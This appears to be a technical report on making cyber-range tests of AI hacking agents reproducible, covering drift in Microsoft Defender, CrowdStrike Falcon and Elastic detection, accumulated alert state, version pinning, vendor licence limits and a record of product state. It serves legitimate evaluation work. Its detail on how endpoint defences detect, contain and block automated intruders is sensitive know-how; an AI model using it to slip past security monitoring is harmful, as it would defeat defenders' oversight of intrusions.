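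According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which summarises the earlier work, changes that maintainers later undid had lasted a median of 114.5 hours, or nearly five days. Two runs a week apart could fall on either side of such a change, while two runs six months apart might miss it entirely. The median excludes changes that nobody undid, such as a rule narrowed in 2021 that is still narrow today. *The Exclusion Ratchet* argues that exceptions of this kind build up and persist, so they would matter more than the short-lived changes when runs are months apart.

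These figures describe the text of the rules. Long and Evans didn't run attacks against the old and new versions, so some of the changes may not have affected what the rules catch. A change also doesn't affect a range until its operator installs it.

### Why file scans are weak evidence about intrusions

It is tempting to take the 3% from the Android study and apply it to a range. There are several reasons to be careful.

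VirusTotal's engines differ from the products that companies buy because suppliers choose the settings, and sometimes the version, that VirusTotal runs. Salem found that VirusTotal's BitDefender engine detected none of the malicious Android apps in two small test sets, apparently because it was an old version made for Windows. The BitDefender app from Google's store detected 56.5% of the malicious apps in one set and 20% in the other. An engine on VirusTotal can therefore change without the commercial product changing, and vice versa.

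A file scan also tests only part of a product. Gashi and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, since a file that the signatures miss may still trigger a behavioural rule when it runs. Detection by the whole product would then vary less than detection by its signature engine alone. But behavioural rules and autonomous response can also change, and file scans don't measure those changes.

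Many steps of an intrusion involve no malicious file. An agent may log in with a stolen password, query Active Directory with an ordinary Windows program or read a shared folder. When it needs a tool, it can write one that no supplier has seen. Studies that rescan known malware for a year provide little evidence about either case.

The biggest difference is that the steps of an intrusion depend on one another, while files don't. If an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and the product's response to each step has a 3% chance of changing in two weeks, the probability that at least one response changes is 1 − 0.97³², or about 62%. This figure is only an illustration, because the 3% comes from a different kind of test and the steps are not really independent. In an alert-only range, one changed response would mean one alert more or less, but in a blocking range, a new block might stop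 the agent at step 5 or send it down a different route. A rate of change that hardly matters for a collection of files can therefore seriously affect the result of an attack.

### Twenty attacks on Microsoft Defender XDR

Measuring how detection results change for complete attacks requires repeating the attacks against a commercial product. Prinos and Brush (2026) did this in May 2026 in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, but their aim was to test AI agents that defend a network by choosing security settings. Changes in the product interfered with their tests, and they reported those changes as one of their main findings.

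The range was an extended version of Game of Active Directory, a practice network with deliberate weaknesses. It had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine across two Active Directory forests. The attacker was NodeZero, a commercial program that carries out penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) without human guidance. It started from a fictional employee's account and tried to steal passwords and move between machines. Each run took one to two hours.

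The defence was Microsoft Defender XDR, which combines Defender for Endpoint with protection for accounts, email and applications. The defending agents could switch on policies such as a rule against stealing credentials from memory. Prinos and Brush left autonomous response at its default setting, full automation. They switched off cloud-delivered protection and automatic sample submission because Microsoft changes its cloud detection on its own schedule.

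Four paired experiments compared two language models as defenders, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B. Each pair began with a baseline attack, with no policies deployed. Each model then chose policies, observed the next attack and, in most cases, chose again. There were four baseline runs and 16 later ones.

In those 16 runs, Defender recorded 4,758 blocks. Of these, 4,707 (99%) came from autonomous response, which neither the researchers nor their agents were controlling, and the other 51 came from policies the agents had chosen.

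There were 111 autonomous blocks in the baseline attack on 18 May and 991 in the baseline attack on 20 May, although both ran in the same lab with no policies. Some types of block also appeared that were not in the earlier logs, including blocks on remote procedure calls (requests that one Windows machine sends to a program on another) and on remote desktop sessions.

The paper doesn't number the pairs in this order. "Pair 2" began with the 18 May baseline and "Pair 1" with the 20 May baseline, so anyone who reads the paper's table from the top sees a fall from 991 to 111. The table below lists the two dated pairs in date order. Its last two columns give the number of autonomous blocks in each model's final run.

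| Pair | Baseline | Final run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Final run, Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 2 (18 May) | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| Pair 1 (20 May) | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| Pair 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Pair 4 | 71 | 34 | 924 |

The number of autonomous blocks can vary widely between runs even when the settings stay the same. In Pair 2, both models finished with the same three policies in blocking mode, but one final run had 387 autonomous blocks and the other had 86. In Pair 4, Foundation-Sec-8B proposed only leaving one setting at its default, so its final run had the same configuration as the baseline, but the count still rose from 71 to 924.

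### What the block counts measure

Blocks can rise ninefold without Defender making nine times as many decisions, because once Defender has contained an account, each attempt by that account to reach another machine can add an entry to the log. If NodeZero tries to open 300 shared files with a contained account, one decision by Defender may produce 300 blocks. Prinos and Brush found that in the runs after the baselines, Defender contained essentially one account, the one from which NodeZero started. The counts therefore depend heavily on how early Defender contained that account and how often NodeZero kept using it.

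Other measures changed much less. The researchers matched the attacker's actions with Defender's records and calculated the share of the resulting events that had any detection. That share was 100% on 18 May and 98.9% on 20 May. The share with any prevention rose from 0% to 2.6%. An alert-only test that reported the detection share would have shown almost no difference between the two days.

Defender's logs also record events unevenly. They list each action against a contained account separately, but show at most one event per program per hour for the policy rules. The rule against stealing login secrets fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows processes rather than the attacker's tools, so a count of its blocks would partly reflect background Windows activity. NodeZero recorded 15 prevented actions, two of which had no matching block in Defender's logs.

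### Possible causes of the jump from 111 to 991

Microsoft may have changed the product between 18 and 20 May. Switching off cloud-delivered protection did not rule this out, because autonomous response also depends on Microsoft's servers, where Microsoft can change the logic without touching the machines in the range. The new types of block fit this explanation, but an unchanged product could also have produced them if NodeZero had tried remote desktop connections with a contained account for the first time on 20 May. The paper gives no version numbers for Defender's engine, platform or detection content, so readers cannot check whether an update arrived in those two days.

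The earlier attacks are another possible explanation. In their first trials, Prinos and Brush found that unresolved alerts piled up and pushed the machines into a high-risk category. Defender then reacted much more aggressively to the next attack, containing accounts, isolating machines and stopping NodeZero's actions so early that several runs in a row produced almost no data. This accumulated state of alerts, risk scores and isolation orders from earlier runs changes how the product treats later ones.

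The later baseline was stricter, as accumulated state would make it. Pair 2 included five more attacks after its baseline. If these took place before 20 May, the second baseline ran on a network with a much longer record of alerts than the first. The researchers later began to clear this record between runs by resolving alerts and incidents, releasing isolated machines and resetting risk scores. The next two baselines had 2 and 71 blocks, and the researchers attribute the drop to the clearing.

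They are probably right that old alerts explain much of the variation, but the evidence has gaps. They started clearing old alerts at one point and kept doing it, so anything Microsoft changed at about the same time would have looked like an effect of the clearing. The two baselines after clearing also differed by a factor of 35. The run with 924 blocks came after clearing had begun, so old alerts can't explain all the variation unless the clearing was incomplete.

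An earlier run may well have affected the result. The researchers could automate every part of the clearing except releasing contained accounts, which someone had to do by hand in Microsoft's web portal. Contained accounts generate these blocks, so if one remained contained from an earlier run, NodeZero would have met blocks from its first minutes, even with every alert resolved and every risk score at zero.

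The timing of the clearing is also slightly unclear. The paper says it was introduced "after Pair 2", and Pair 2 had the earlier baseline. Read literally, the clearing could already have been in use on 20 May, which would make old alerts a less likely cause of the 991 blocks. But the paper contrasts Pairs 1 and 2 with Pairs 3 and 4 when it explains the clearing's effect, so both of the earlier baselines most likely ran without it.

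Finally, the attack itself differed slightly between runs. NodeZero used the same template each time, but the order and timing of its actions varied, as did the passwords it reused. The 20 May baseline produced 1,790 matched events, 21% more than the 1,475 on 18 May, but a somewhat longer attack can't by itself explain nine times as many blocks. A different choice of account might, because Defender blocked only one account. If NodeZero had found an administrator's password early on 18 May but relied on the employee's account on 20 May, the counts could have differed by this much even if the product had not changed.

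Both authors work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero, the product they chose as the attacker. A company that sells automated attacks has some interest in showing that defences are unpredictable. The block counts come from Microsoft's logs, though, so this interest affects the interpretation more than the numbers. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers one lab, one attacker and one detection product, with a single baseline attack at the start of each pair.

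Prinos and Brush describe the product's autonomous behaviour as variable and say it depends on conditions that include accumulated activity and the choice of accounts. Their results show that a tester can leave every setting alone and still face a very different defence two days later, but they don't establish that Microsoft's updates caused the difference.

### Three sources of change

The difference of 880 blocks between the two baselines can be written as a sum. Let B(d, h) be the average number of blocks when NodeZero attacks the product as it stood on date d, with history h left by earlier runs. Then:

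880 = [B(20 May, h₂) − B(18 May, h₂)] + [B(18 May, h₂) − B(18 May, h₁)] + chance

Here h₁ and h₂ are the histories before the first and second baselines. The first bracket is product drift, because only the product's date differs. The second is the effect of accumulated state on an unchanged product. The last term covers attacker randomness, which is variation in the same attacker's choices from run to run, and any inconsistency in the product's results, like the unexplained flips on VirusTotal. The experiment measured only the sum of these three terms, 880, so it can't separate them. Any of them could be negative if the others are large enough to offset it.

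File scans avoid most of this difficulty because they involve no attacker decisions, and the researchers' earlier scans leave no trail of alerts on a network. Scans therefore provide a lot of evidence about updates, though little about intrusions.

The three sources of variation in a range need different remedies, because adding runs reduces only the error from attacker randomness. With four times as many runs on each date, the typical error this randomness causes in the average is about half as large. Product drift remains, because every run on the later date uses the changed product. More runs can make accumulated state worse, since each one may leave new alerts behind.

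Restoring the range's machines from saved copies doesn't necessarily remove accumulated state. Defender's alerts, incidents and risk scores are on Microsoft's servers, so a workstation can return to exactly the state it had on Monday morning while Microsoft still treats it as compromised by Monday afternoon's attack. Drift on those servers also survives a restore. Distinguishing drift from accumulated state takes planned comparisons, such as repeating a fixed attack with a clean history on both dates.

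AI agents are likely to make this harder than it was with NodeZero. A language model can choose a new plan in every run, as Claude Mythos Preview's three successes and seven failures on an undefended range suggest. One model's run can also change how the defences treat the next model. Suppose testers run a noisy model in the morning and a quiet one in the afternoon, and the supplier changes nothing in between. The noisy model sets off 300 alerts, Defender raises the risk scores of half the machines, and the quiet model then loses its account at the first suspicious login. The quiet model gets the worse result, although it might have finished the attack if it had run first.

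## Can a detection product be frozen, and do suppliers' terms allow it?

Testers could rule out product drift by running the old and new models against exactly the same product. This requires pinning, which means holding a component at a chosen version. Elastic, CrowdStrike and Microsoft all offer some form of it, but their controls cover only files on the tester's machines, and no customer can pin the supplier's servers. CrowdStrike's controls probably don't cover all of the local files either.

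It also matters whether a control can restore an old version or only stop future updates. Suppose testers run a model in May without pinning anything, then decide in November to repeat the test with a new model. Stopping updates in November would not help, because they need the version from May.

### Elastic Defend

Elastic lets an operator turn off automatic updates for a group of machines and choose a date, and the machines then use the protection content from that date. According to Elastic, this content includes threat detections, global exceptions, malware models and rule packages. One setting therefore freezes several components that otherwise change at different rates.

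A date remains selectable for 18 months, so content from 1 May 2026 would be available until about 1 November 2027. Machines already using that content can keep it until somebody picks a later date or turns automatic updates back on, after which they can't return to it. Elastic's instructions don't cover what happens if a tester rebuilds a machine after the date has expired and assigns it to the old settings. If the new machine can't download the expired files, the tester could keep using the frozen range but could not rebuild any of its machines with the same content.

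Setting a date doesn't fix the sensor's version, and the list of content depends on that version, so the same date may give slightly different files on two versions. A tester should keep both the date and the version the same. The setting also applies only to files that the sensor downloads, so it presumably has no effect on Elastic's online check for known false alarms.

### CrowdStrike Falcon

CrowdStrike has separate controls for the sensor and for its content. According to a guide by the service provider Inventive HQ, the sensor can follow the newest version automatically, stay one or two versions behind it, remain on a specific version, or receive no updates from the cloud. Mount Holyoke gives "one version behind" as the default. Under that setting the sensor version still changes with every release, so a test series needs a specific version. Keeping the sensor on one version also keeps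 Falcon's machine-learning models unchanged.

In its review of the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike promised customers more control over when and where they received content updates. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) announced content pinning, which locks machines to a specific content version. An operator can now pin a category of content to a chosen version, which stops its automatic updates, or in most cases pause the category's updates.

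CrowdStrike also offers a delay of up to 72 hours, but this is a poor substitute for pinning a version, because a machine kept three days behind still receives six months of updates between May and November. Pausing updates is better, but it leaves each machine on whatever version it has at that moment. If the operator pauses updates halfway through a staged release, two workstations in the same range could stay on different versions for months.

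It is unclear how old a version an operator can pin. CrowdStrike's *Content Update Policies*, a reference for programmers, describes a request that returns the versions available for pinning in each category. The operator therefore has to choose from CrowdStrike's list, and the reference doesn't specify how long a version stays on it.

For an intrusion test, the most important question is whether these controls apply to behavioural detections. CrowdStrike's guide for administrators describes one controllable category as "rapid response allow/block listing", so pinning that category may not pin behavioural detections. The description is narrower than "Rapid Response Content", the similar term CrowdStrike used in 2024 for behavioural patterns, including the one that crashed Windows.

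*FALCON ADMINISTRATOR*, a set of anonymous study notes on the diagram-sharing site Coggle, divides Falcon's channel files into six categories, including a separate one for behavioural detections. The table combines the notes' descriptions with the controls in CrowdStrike's guide.

| Category | Contents | Operator's control |
|---|---|---|
| System critical | Core updates for stable operation | Delay, no pause, possibly a pin |
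| Sensor operations | Compatibility with Windows and Linux versions | Delay, pause or pin |
| Vulnerability management | Definitions of known software weaknesses | Delay, pause or pin |
| Rapid response, allow and block lists | Corrections for false alarms and missed detections | Delay, pause or pin |
| Rapid response, behavioural | Behavioural detection and prevention logic | None in the guide |
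| Customer-initiated | The customer's own policy settings | Changes when the customer edits them |

The entry for system-critical content is marked "possibly" because the guide is ambiguous. According to the guide, this category cannot be paused, yet its settings include a pinned version. In the guide's example, the other three categories are pinned and this one is on a 24-hour delay.

If the notes are right, a tester can pin everything CrowdStrike allows and still receive new behavioural detections, the part of the product an intruding agent is most likely to trigger. Anonymous study notes are weak evidence, and CrowdStrike's 2024 promise was about exactly this kind of content. Still, the company had little reason to add "allow/block listing" to the category's description if the category also covered behavioural detections. Testers should assume that these detections keep changing unless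 CrowdStrike confirms otherwise.

Pinning Falcon's content can also weaken it. According to the same notes, a sensor that no longer receives sensor-operations updates may enter a reduced mode with limited logging, because those updates let it work with new versions of Windows and Linux. If a tester pins Falcon in May and lets Windows update all summer, the pinned sensor could be weaker in November than the normal product was in either month. The operating system therefore has to stay at one version too.

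### Microsoft Defender

Microsoft documents commands that undo updates on Windows machines. Its June 2026 notice announcing separate updates for the EDR sensor includes a similar command for that sensor.

| Component | Versions an operator can return to |
|---|---|
| Security intelligence | The previous one, or the one that came with Windows |
| Engine | The previous one |
| Platform | The previous one, or the one that came with Windows |
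| EDR sensor | The previous one if the machine has a backup, or the one that came with Windows |

Neither choice is much use to someone in November who wants the product as it was in May. The commands can restore only the previous security intelligence, which may be just hours old, or the version that came with Windows, which may be years old. The 2020 releases of Windows 10, for example, included a Defender platform from September 2019.

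Operators can stop updates more reliably by controlling where Defender gets them. Microsoft lets customers distribute updates from their own update server or a shared folder. If an operator puts one package in that folder, never replaces it and blocks every other source, the machines have nothing newer to install.

A tester might also save a package in May and reinstall it later. Microsoft offers the latest security intelligence as a program that anyone can download and run, so saving a copy is easy, but an old copy may not install. In *Manual install of Microsoft Defender Antivirus update* (2022), a thread on Microsoft's forum, a user reports rolling an offline laptop back from version 1.359.59.0 to 1.359.45.0 and running a saved package, which didn't change the version. An ordinary update worked as soon as the laptop was online.

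A reply in the thread insisted that the package didn't need a connection, and nobody found out why it had failed. The user never mentioned the package's version, and the package could have been the wrong one for the laptop's processor. One failed attempt doesn't show that archived packages can't work, but Microsoft doesn't document reinstalling them. Testers would need to test reinstallation with their own package before relying on it.

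Windows installation images look more promising. Organisations use these files to install Windows on new machines, and Microsoft publishes a kit for updating the copy of Defender inside them, made up of a Defender package and a script that applies it. Each package combines fixed versions of Defender's parts, so package 1.431.97.0, for instance, always has platform 4.18.25050.5. Testers could save the kit in May and apply it in November to a clean image with an older Defender. This would be an upgrade, so there is no obvious reason for it to fail. However, Microsoft doesn't describe this use, and testers would have to keep the new machines from connecting to Microsoft's update servers afterwards.

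Linux machines are easier to freeze. Microsoft lets customers run a local mirror server that downloads security intelligence and passes it on to the Linux machines, by default every eight hours. If the tester stops the download script, the mirror's content stays fixed. The tester can also turn off automatic updates on the Linux machines and prevent them from turning to Microsoft's cloud when the mirror fails. Each download includes the latest compatible engine, so the machines don't end up with new signatures that their engine is too old to use.

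The script can move the previous package into a backup folder, and Microsoft says customers can return to it from there. Defender on Linux therefore accepts at least the package before the current one. A tester could build a much longer archive by copying every download to a separate folder, although Microsoft doesn't promise that packages from months ago will still load. These settings originally required a configuration file on each Linux machine, but Microsoft has since added them to its management portals.

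None of this holds Defender's autonomous response, which was behind 99% of the blocks in Prinos and Brush's attacks.

### Open rule sets

Public detection rules are much easier to pin because they are plain text files that anyone can copy. Sigma and Elastic both publish theirs through Git, which records every change to a collection of files. Each recorded state is called a commit and has an identifier that Git calculates from its contents. A tester who writes down the identifier can retrieve exactly the same files years later if the collection is still online. Maintainers also give some commits a release name, which is easier to read, but they can move the name to a different commit, so the identifier is the safer record.

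Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic, uses rules from several suppliers, some of which offer only their current file for download. The tester should therefore save a copy of each file with its checksum, a short code calculated from the contents that can be used later to check whether the file has changed. Each rule has an identification number and a revision number, so it is easy to find the rules that differ between two files.

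The tester has to pin the programs that use the rules along with the rules themselves, because a pinned rule can behave differently if those programs change. Sigma rules are written in a general format, and a converter translates each one into the query language of a particular log-analysis system. A new version of the converter may turn the same rule into a different query. Suricata's rules also depend on the version of its engine, and Elastic's central rules need the right data from the sensor.

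### What a virtual machine snapshot leaves out

The machines in a range are usually virtual, so a tester can save a snapshot of each one, which is a copy of its disk, and often its memory, at one moment. Restoring a May snapshot in November brings back the engine, content files and local settings the machine had in May, including versions the supplier no longer offers. Testers may therefore be tempted to rely on snapshots wherever the suppliers' own controls fall short.

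However, a snapshot leaves out everything on the supplier's servers, including cloud verdicts and data accumulated from earlier runs. It may also leave out the product's settings if the operator manages them through the supplier's online console. If a colleague changed the console setting from alert-only to blocking in August, a machine restored from a May snapshot could start blocking soon after it connects.

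The restored machine may also update before the test begins. An operator can set Defender to download updates at startup, or to force an update at the next sign-in if the machine has missed some. A machine saved in May has missed six months of them. The tester should turn updates off before taking the snapshot, because the restored machine may otherwise connect and replace its old content before anyone can change the setting.

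The clock on a restored machine could also prevent the sensor from connecting to its servers, so that it loses part of its protection even though every file is exactly as it was in May. The machine may continue from the time of the snapshot, or it may take the current time from the computer it runs on. If its clock is still set to May, a certificate that the supplier issued in September will appear not yet valid. If its clock is set to November, a certificate saved with the machine may have expired.

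Some products also check their own age. Each version of Microsoft Defender for Linux expires after nine months, so a version that was four months old when the tester saved the machine in May would expire in October. The expired version still receives security intelligence, but it reports a health problem, and Microsoft recommends replacing it.

Disconnecting the range from the internet prevents unwanted updates but also cuts off the product's cloud layer. According to the Coggle notes, a Falcon sensor that can't reach CrowdStrike's servers tries again after ten minutes and then uninstalls itself. The notes list this under the network requirements for installation, so it probably applies only to new sensors. A tester building an isolated range should install Falcon while the machines are online, check that it works, and only then save and disconnect them.

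### Must customers update?

A supplier can press its customers to update in several ways, with very different consequences for a tester. The contract may require updates, support may end, a warranty may lapse, or the software may stop working properly.

The main clauses of CrowdStrike's Terms and Conditions do not require customers to install updates. However, customers must use the product "in accordance with any applicable Documentation", so a technical manual could in principle impose that duty. This seems unlikely to prevent pinning, because CrowdStrike's documentation explains how to do it. Elastic strongly advises customers to leave automatic updates on, but its instructions for turning them off mention no obligation to do so.

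Microsoft states more firmly on its support page that Defender Antivirus "requires monthly updates", but the consequence it gives for falling behind is reduced support. A support page isn't a licence, so any legal duty to update would have to appear in the agreements for Windows or Defender for Endpoint.

Microsoft gives full support only to the latest engine and platform. For the two versions before that, it offers "technical upgrade support", which means it may answer questions but will ask the customer to upgrade if the problem needs a fix. It doesn't support anything older. Under this rule, the August 2025 platform had full support for only 34 days, until its successor came out. Microsoft's list of releases still labelled the August version as fully supported in November, though, so the company may apply the rule less strictly in practice. An unsupported version keeps running, so a tester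 can still do the test, but without help from Microsoft.

Two of CrowdStrike's warranties depend on updates. Under its terms, one of them, the ordinary product warranty, doesn't cover faults "due to a failure to use an applicable Update". If a tester holds back an update and the sensor then fails in a way the update would have prevented, CrowdStrike owes nothing under that warranty.

The other warranty is for Falcon Complete, a service in which CrowdStrike's staff manage the product for the customer. The *Falcon Complete Warranty* offers $2,000 for each affected machine after a ransomware attack, up to a total of $1 million or $2 million, and requires the current sensor version or one of the two before it. An agreement from CrowdStrike (2021) already required the latest version or "one of the immediately two prior production versions" on the machines that were attacked. A pinned sensor can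 fall outside this limit within three months. Windows sensor 7.25, for example, was three versions behind after at most 82 days.

Losing this warranty hardly matters inside a range, where it would almost certainly not pay out anyway. The 2021 agreement covered only unauthorised access by third parties, a term that excluded the customer and its staff. An AI agent that the testers start themselves doesn't fit that description. But the agreement also required all of the customer's covered machines to keep CrowdStrike's recommended settings at all times. A company that put an alert-only range under the same subscription as its offices might have endangered the warranty on its office computers. The current warranty has a similar condition, so a separate subscription for the range is a sensible precaution.

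Not all suppliers link their warranties to the sensor's version. The warranty from SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, requires supported operating systems and the company's recommended configuration, but it doesn't explicitly require customers to update SentinelOne's software. It also excludes malware that the customer introduces for testing.

Technical enforcement is harder to avoid than any of these conditions. In 2022, Microsoft announced that versions of Defender for Linux older than 101.62.64 would stop receiving security intelligence. A tester could still run the old program, but only with old security intelligence. In another notice, Microsoft warned that very old versions for Mac and Linux could enter an invalid state and lose protection. It also told customers to avoid installing from previously downloaded packages, but a tester with an archive wants to install from them.

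Some suppliers also limit what a pin can do. ESET's *Configure automatic application updates* explains how to stop the company's antivirus software from updating past a chosen version, but adds that security and stability updates install regardless. With OPSWAT's MetaDefender Core, which scans files using several antivirus engines, customers can temporarily hold the engine versions they have. OPSWAT's *Are older antivirus engine module versions available for downgrade?* says they can't go back to older versions, because the company doesn't keep or distribute them.

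The table applies these time limits to a range whose operators installed the newest available versions on 1 May 2026, pinned them, and used the range again on 1 November. The macOS figure is the least well supported because it comes from a forum post, *Defender for endpoint expiration* (djolenole, 2025).

| Component pinned on 1 May | Position on 1 November |
|---|---|
| Elastic Defend content | Still selectable for another year |
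| Falcon sensor, normal track | Outside the version limit of the Falcon Complete warranty |
| Falcon sensor, long-term track | A December release, with support until the following December |
| Defender engine and platform, Windows | Unsupported, but still runs |
| Defender, Linux | Within its nine months if it was less than three months old in May |
| Defender, macOS | Expired, if its life is six months |

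None of these limits rules out the comparison on Windows for a gap of six months. After a year or more, Elastic's dated content is the only item in the table that a tester could still confidently expect to get from the supplier.

### Archiving, sharing and publishing

Even if a tester can keep an old version working, other researchers may not be allowed to use it. CrowdStrike's terms forbid customers to "distribute or otherwise transfer" a product to any third party. The definition of "product" includes its updates, so the ban appears to cover channel files as well as the sensor. A university that saved Falcon's content couldn't send it to another university to repeat the experiment without CrowdStrike's agreement, even if both were customers.

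The terms let outside contractors use the product, but only on the customer's behalf and under a duty of confidentiality. An independent team checking the customer's results would have trouble meeting those conditions. The terms also forbid customers to reverse engineer the product, except where the law gives them that right. This makes it risky to take apart two channel files to find out which detections changed between May and November.

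Keeping a private archive is less of a problem while the subscription lasts. The terms allow several copies of the software, up to the number of machines the customer has paid for. When the agreement ends, the customer must stop using the product and remove the software from its "endpoints", which the terms define to include a "virtual machine image". The customer would therefore seem to have to remove Falcon from archived snapshots or delete them, even if nobody intends to start those machines again.

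Whether or not they pin the product, customers also may not "publish any performance data" about Falcon, although they may compare it with other products for their own use. A table showing how many of an agent's actions Falcon blocked could easily count as performance data. Testers therefore have a reason to leave the product's name out of their results, which makes those results harder for others to repeat.

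The licence also covers only the customer's own internal security purposes, and excludes use "for the development of any product or service". An AI company that tested an unreleased model against Falcon might be using it for product development. A government institute testing somebody else's model would have to argue that it was protecting its own systems. CrowdStrike can suspend a customer who breaks these restrictions, and a suspension halfway through a test series would end the comparison. However, any separate agreement between CrowdStrike and the customer overrides these standard terms. An organisation planning to publish results should negotiate such an agreement before the first run, with explicit permission to test AI agents, keep old versions and name the product.

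With Elastic's date setting, testers can publish the date and the sensor version, and another Elastic customer can select the same content within the 18 months without receiving any files from them. Elastic's and Microsoft's update instructions don't cover passing saved packages to other researchers, so the licence determines whether testers may do this. With open rules, anyone can use a published commit identifier to download the same files from the public collection.

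## What must be recorded to know which product was tested?

Testers who cannot pin a product's version can still keep a product-state record, a stored list of every version, setting and content file in force during an intrusion run. The record lets them check whether two runs used the same product files and settings and, if not, which parts differed, though it doesn't prevent product drift. Much of this information is hard to recover later. For example, Microsoft's download page for Defender updates shows only the newest version, so a tester looking there in September will not find the version from March.

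### The fields of the record

| Field | What to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program versions | Full build numbers of the sensor, platform and engine on every machine | Machines in one range can run different builds |
| Detection content | The version of each type of content and a hash of each file | Content changes far more often than the programs |
| Central rules | The release or commit, the rules that are switched on, and the operator's edits | An installed rule raises no alerts while it is off |
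| Policy and exclusions | A full export of the settings for each group of machines | One exclusion can hide an attack tool completely |
| Cloud features | Whether each is on, and whether the machines can reach the supplier | A feature can be on while a firewall blocks it |
| Autonomous response | Its level, and any accounts or machines exempt from it | It can end a run without the operator's involvement |
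| Accumulated state | Open alerts, risk scores, isolated machines and contained accounts | Earlier runs can make the product stricter |
| Last update | The time at which each component last changed | Testers can match an update with the agent's steps |

If a content file has the same hash (a checksum) on two machines, it is the same file, even if the version numbers differ. Different hashes don't prove that the files detect different things, because a supplier may have repackaged a file without changing what it detects.

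The record has to cover every machine, because both engines and content can differ between operating systems. Microsoft's March 2026 releases of Defender had content version 1.449.16.0 on Windows and 1.445.553.0 on Linux. An agent that moved from a Linux server to a Windows workstation would have faced newer content during its attack.

### Reading the fields from Microsoft Defender

On Windows, the *Get-MpComputerStatus* command returns most of the version numbers. The example output in Microsoft's documentation includes the versions of the engine, the antivirus service and the content, the time of the last content update, and whether real-time protection and behaviour monitoring are on. An operator can run the command on many machines from one place and save the results.

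Defender's network inspection has its own engine and content, with separate version numbers. In Microsoft's example, the antivirus content is dated 3:01 a.m. and the network content 1:30 p.m. the same day. These times have no time zone, so testers should record each machine's time zone and convert all times to one standard before comparing them with the agent's log.

The example output has no field for the EDR sensor, cloud-delivered protection, exclusions, autonomous response, open alerts or risk scores. Another command, Get-MpPreference, returns local settings such as exclusions. Alerts and risk scores are stored on Microsoft's servers, but testers can collect them automatically. Prinos and Brush did this with a program that checked each machine's health and risk score before an experiment and looked for old alerts.

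Windows also logs Defender's updates and detections between status checks. According to Microsoft, event 2000 records a content update, with the old and new versions and the source of the update. Microsoft's *Event ID 2002* describes a similar entry for the engine. These descriptions are for older versions of Windows, so testers should confirm that their own machines log the same details. According to Microsoft's troubleshooting guide, the log entry for a detection also includes the content and engine versions in use. A tester can therefore tell which content version produced a detection, even if the machine updated twice that day.

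The content version doesn't cover Defender's dynamic security intelligence, so two machines may report the same version when only one has these extra definitions. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Events* lists the relevant log entries: event 2010 is logged when extra definitions arrive, 2011 when outdated ones are deleted, 2012 when an attempt to fetch them fails, and 2013 when all of them are deleted. A tester could run the removal command from Microsoft's download page on every machine before the agent starts, and the log would then show any extra definitions that arrived later.

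### Reading the fields from Elastic Defend

Elastic publishes its detection content with a manifest, a versioned list of the files. According to Elastic's release notes, the February 2025 content update that reduced crashes on Windows had manifest version 1.0.1381. The record should include both the manifest version and the sensor version.

If the operator has fixed the content at a chosen date, the policy stores that date, and Elastic provides a space for a note about the choice. If automatic updates are on, the tester can download the manifest from the address the sensors use and save a copy before and after the run. This is slightly less reliable because, during a staged release, the machines may have a different version from the one the tester downloads.

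Elastic has a second manifest with a confusingly similar version number. This "artifact manifest" is included in the response when an operator requests a policy through Elastic's API. In Elastic's example, the policy has Elastic Defend version 8.5.0 and manifest version 1.0.2, but the file shown is an exception list, which is almost certainly empty because it is only 14 bytes long. A tester who entered 1.0.2 as the content version would have recorded the state of the exceptions but not of the malware models or behavioural rules.

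The record should still list the exceptions manifest separately, because a new exception can remove an alert. Elastic gives two hashes for each file, one for its decoded contents and one for the encoded form it sends. The decoded hash is better for comparison, since the encoded hash could change even if the contents don't.

### Why the record needs two readings

Testers should make the record just before the agent starts and again just after it stops. If the two records match and the log contains no updates in between, the local files and settings probably stayed constant, though the supplier's servers may still have changed. Matching records alone are weaker evidence, because Defender could have fetched extra definitions an hour into the run and deleted them before the end.

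The second reading also lists the accumulated open alerts, isolated machines and contained accounts that the testers need to clear. The first reading of the next run shows whether they missed any.

If the readings differ, the agent faced more than one version of the product. The effect on the result depends on when the update arrived and whether the product was blocking. Suppose a workstation receives new content between the agent's steps 14 and 15. In an alert-only range without responders, the attack result is still valid, but the alerts from step 15 onwards come from a different version of the product. In a blocking range, steps 1 to 14 show what the agent did against the old content, and later steps may depend on the new content. An update that arrives after the agent's last action does not affect what the agent did.

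The timing alone doesn't prove that the update changed the result. If a password-stealing tool worked at step 9 and failed at step 20, the new content could be the cause, but the agent might also have used different options or tried a better-protected machine. The detection's log entry would show that the new content was in use, but not whether the old content would also have caught the tool.

Discarding every run with an update in it would skew the results, because long runs are more likely to include one. If updates arrive at random, three times a day on average, a run of T hours has none with probability e^(−T/8), which is about 78% for a two-hour run and 15% for a 15-hour run. The tester would keep most of the quick runs and lose most of the slow ones, so the average time would look shorter than it was, and a slow but capable model could lose nearly all its successes. A better approach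 is to keep and mark the runs with updates, and report the results both with and without them.

### Microsoft's version numbers in March and September 2026

Microsoft's published Defender versions show how much one can learn from a record of version numbers alone. The table gives the newest public versions on three dates in 2026. Those for the first date come from an earlier copy of Microsoft's download page.

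| Date | Content | Engine | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1.445.301.0 | 1.1.26010.1 | 4.18.26010.5 |
| 4 September | 1.459.49.0 | 1.1.26080.3 | 4.18.26080.3 |
| 17 November | 1.463.339.0 | 1.1.26100.4 | 4.18.26100.4 |

Going by the year and month in the engine and platform numbers, a machine with the newest versions would have had January's releases on 1 March and August's, seven monthly releases later, on 4 September.

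The second part of the content number seems to follow the engine, rising by two each month. It was 445 with January's engine, 449 with March's, 451 with April's, 459 with August's and 463 with October's. Microsoft doesn't present this as a rule on its pages, but testers can use the pattern to check for mismatches. If a machine reported content 1.459.49.0 with engine 1.1.26010.1, it would be running August-series content on a January engine, and some of the newer detections might not work.

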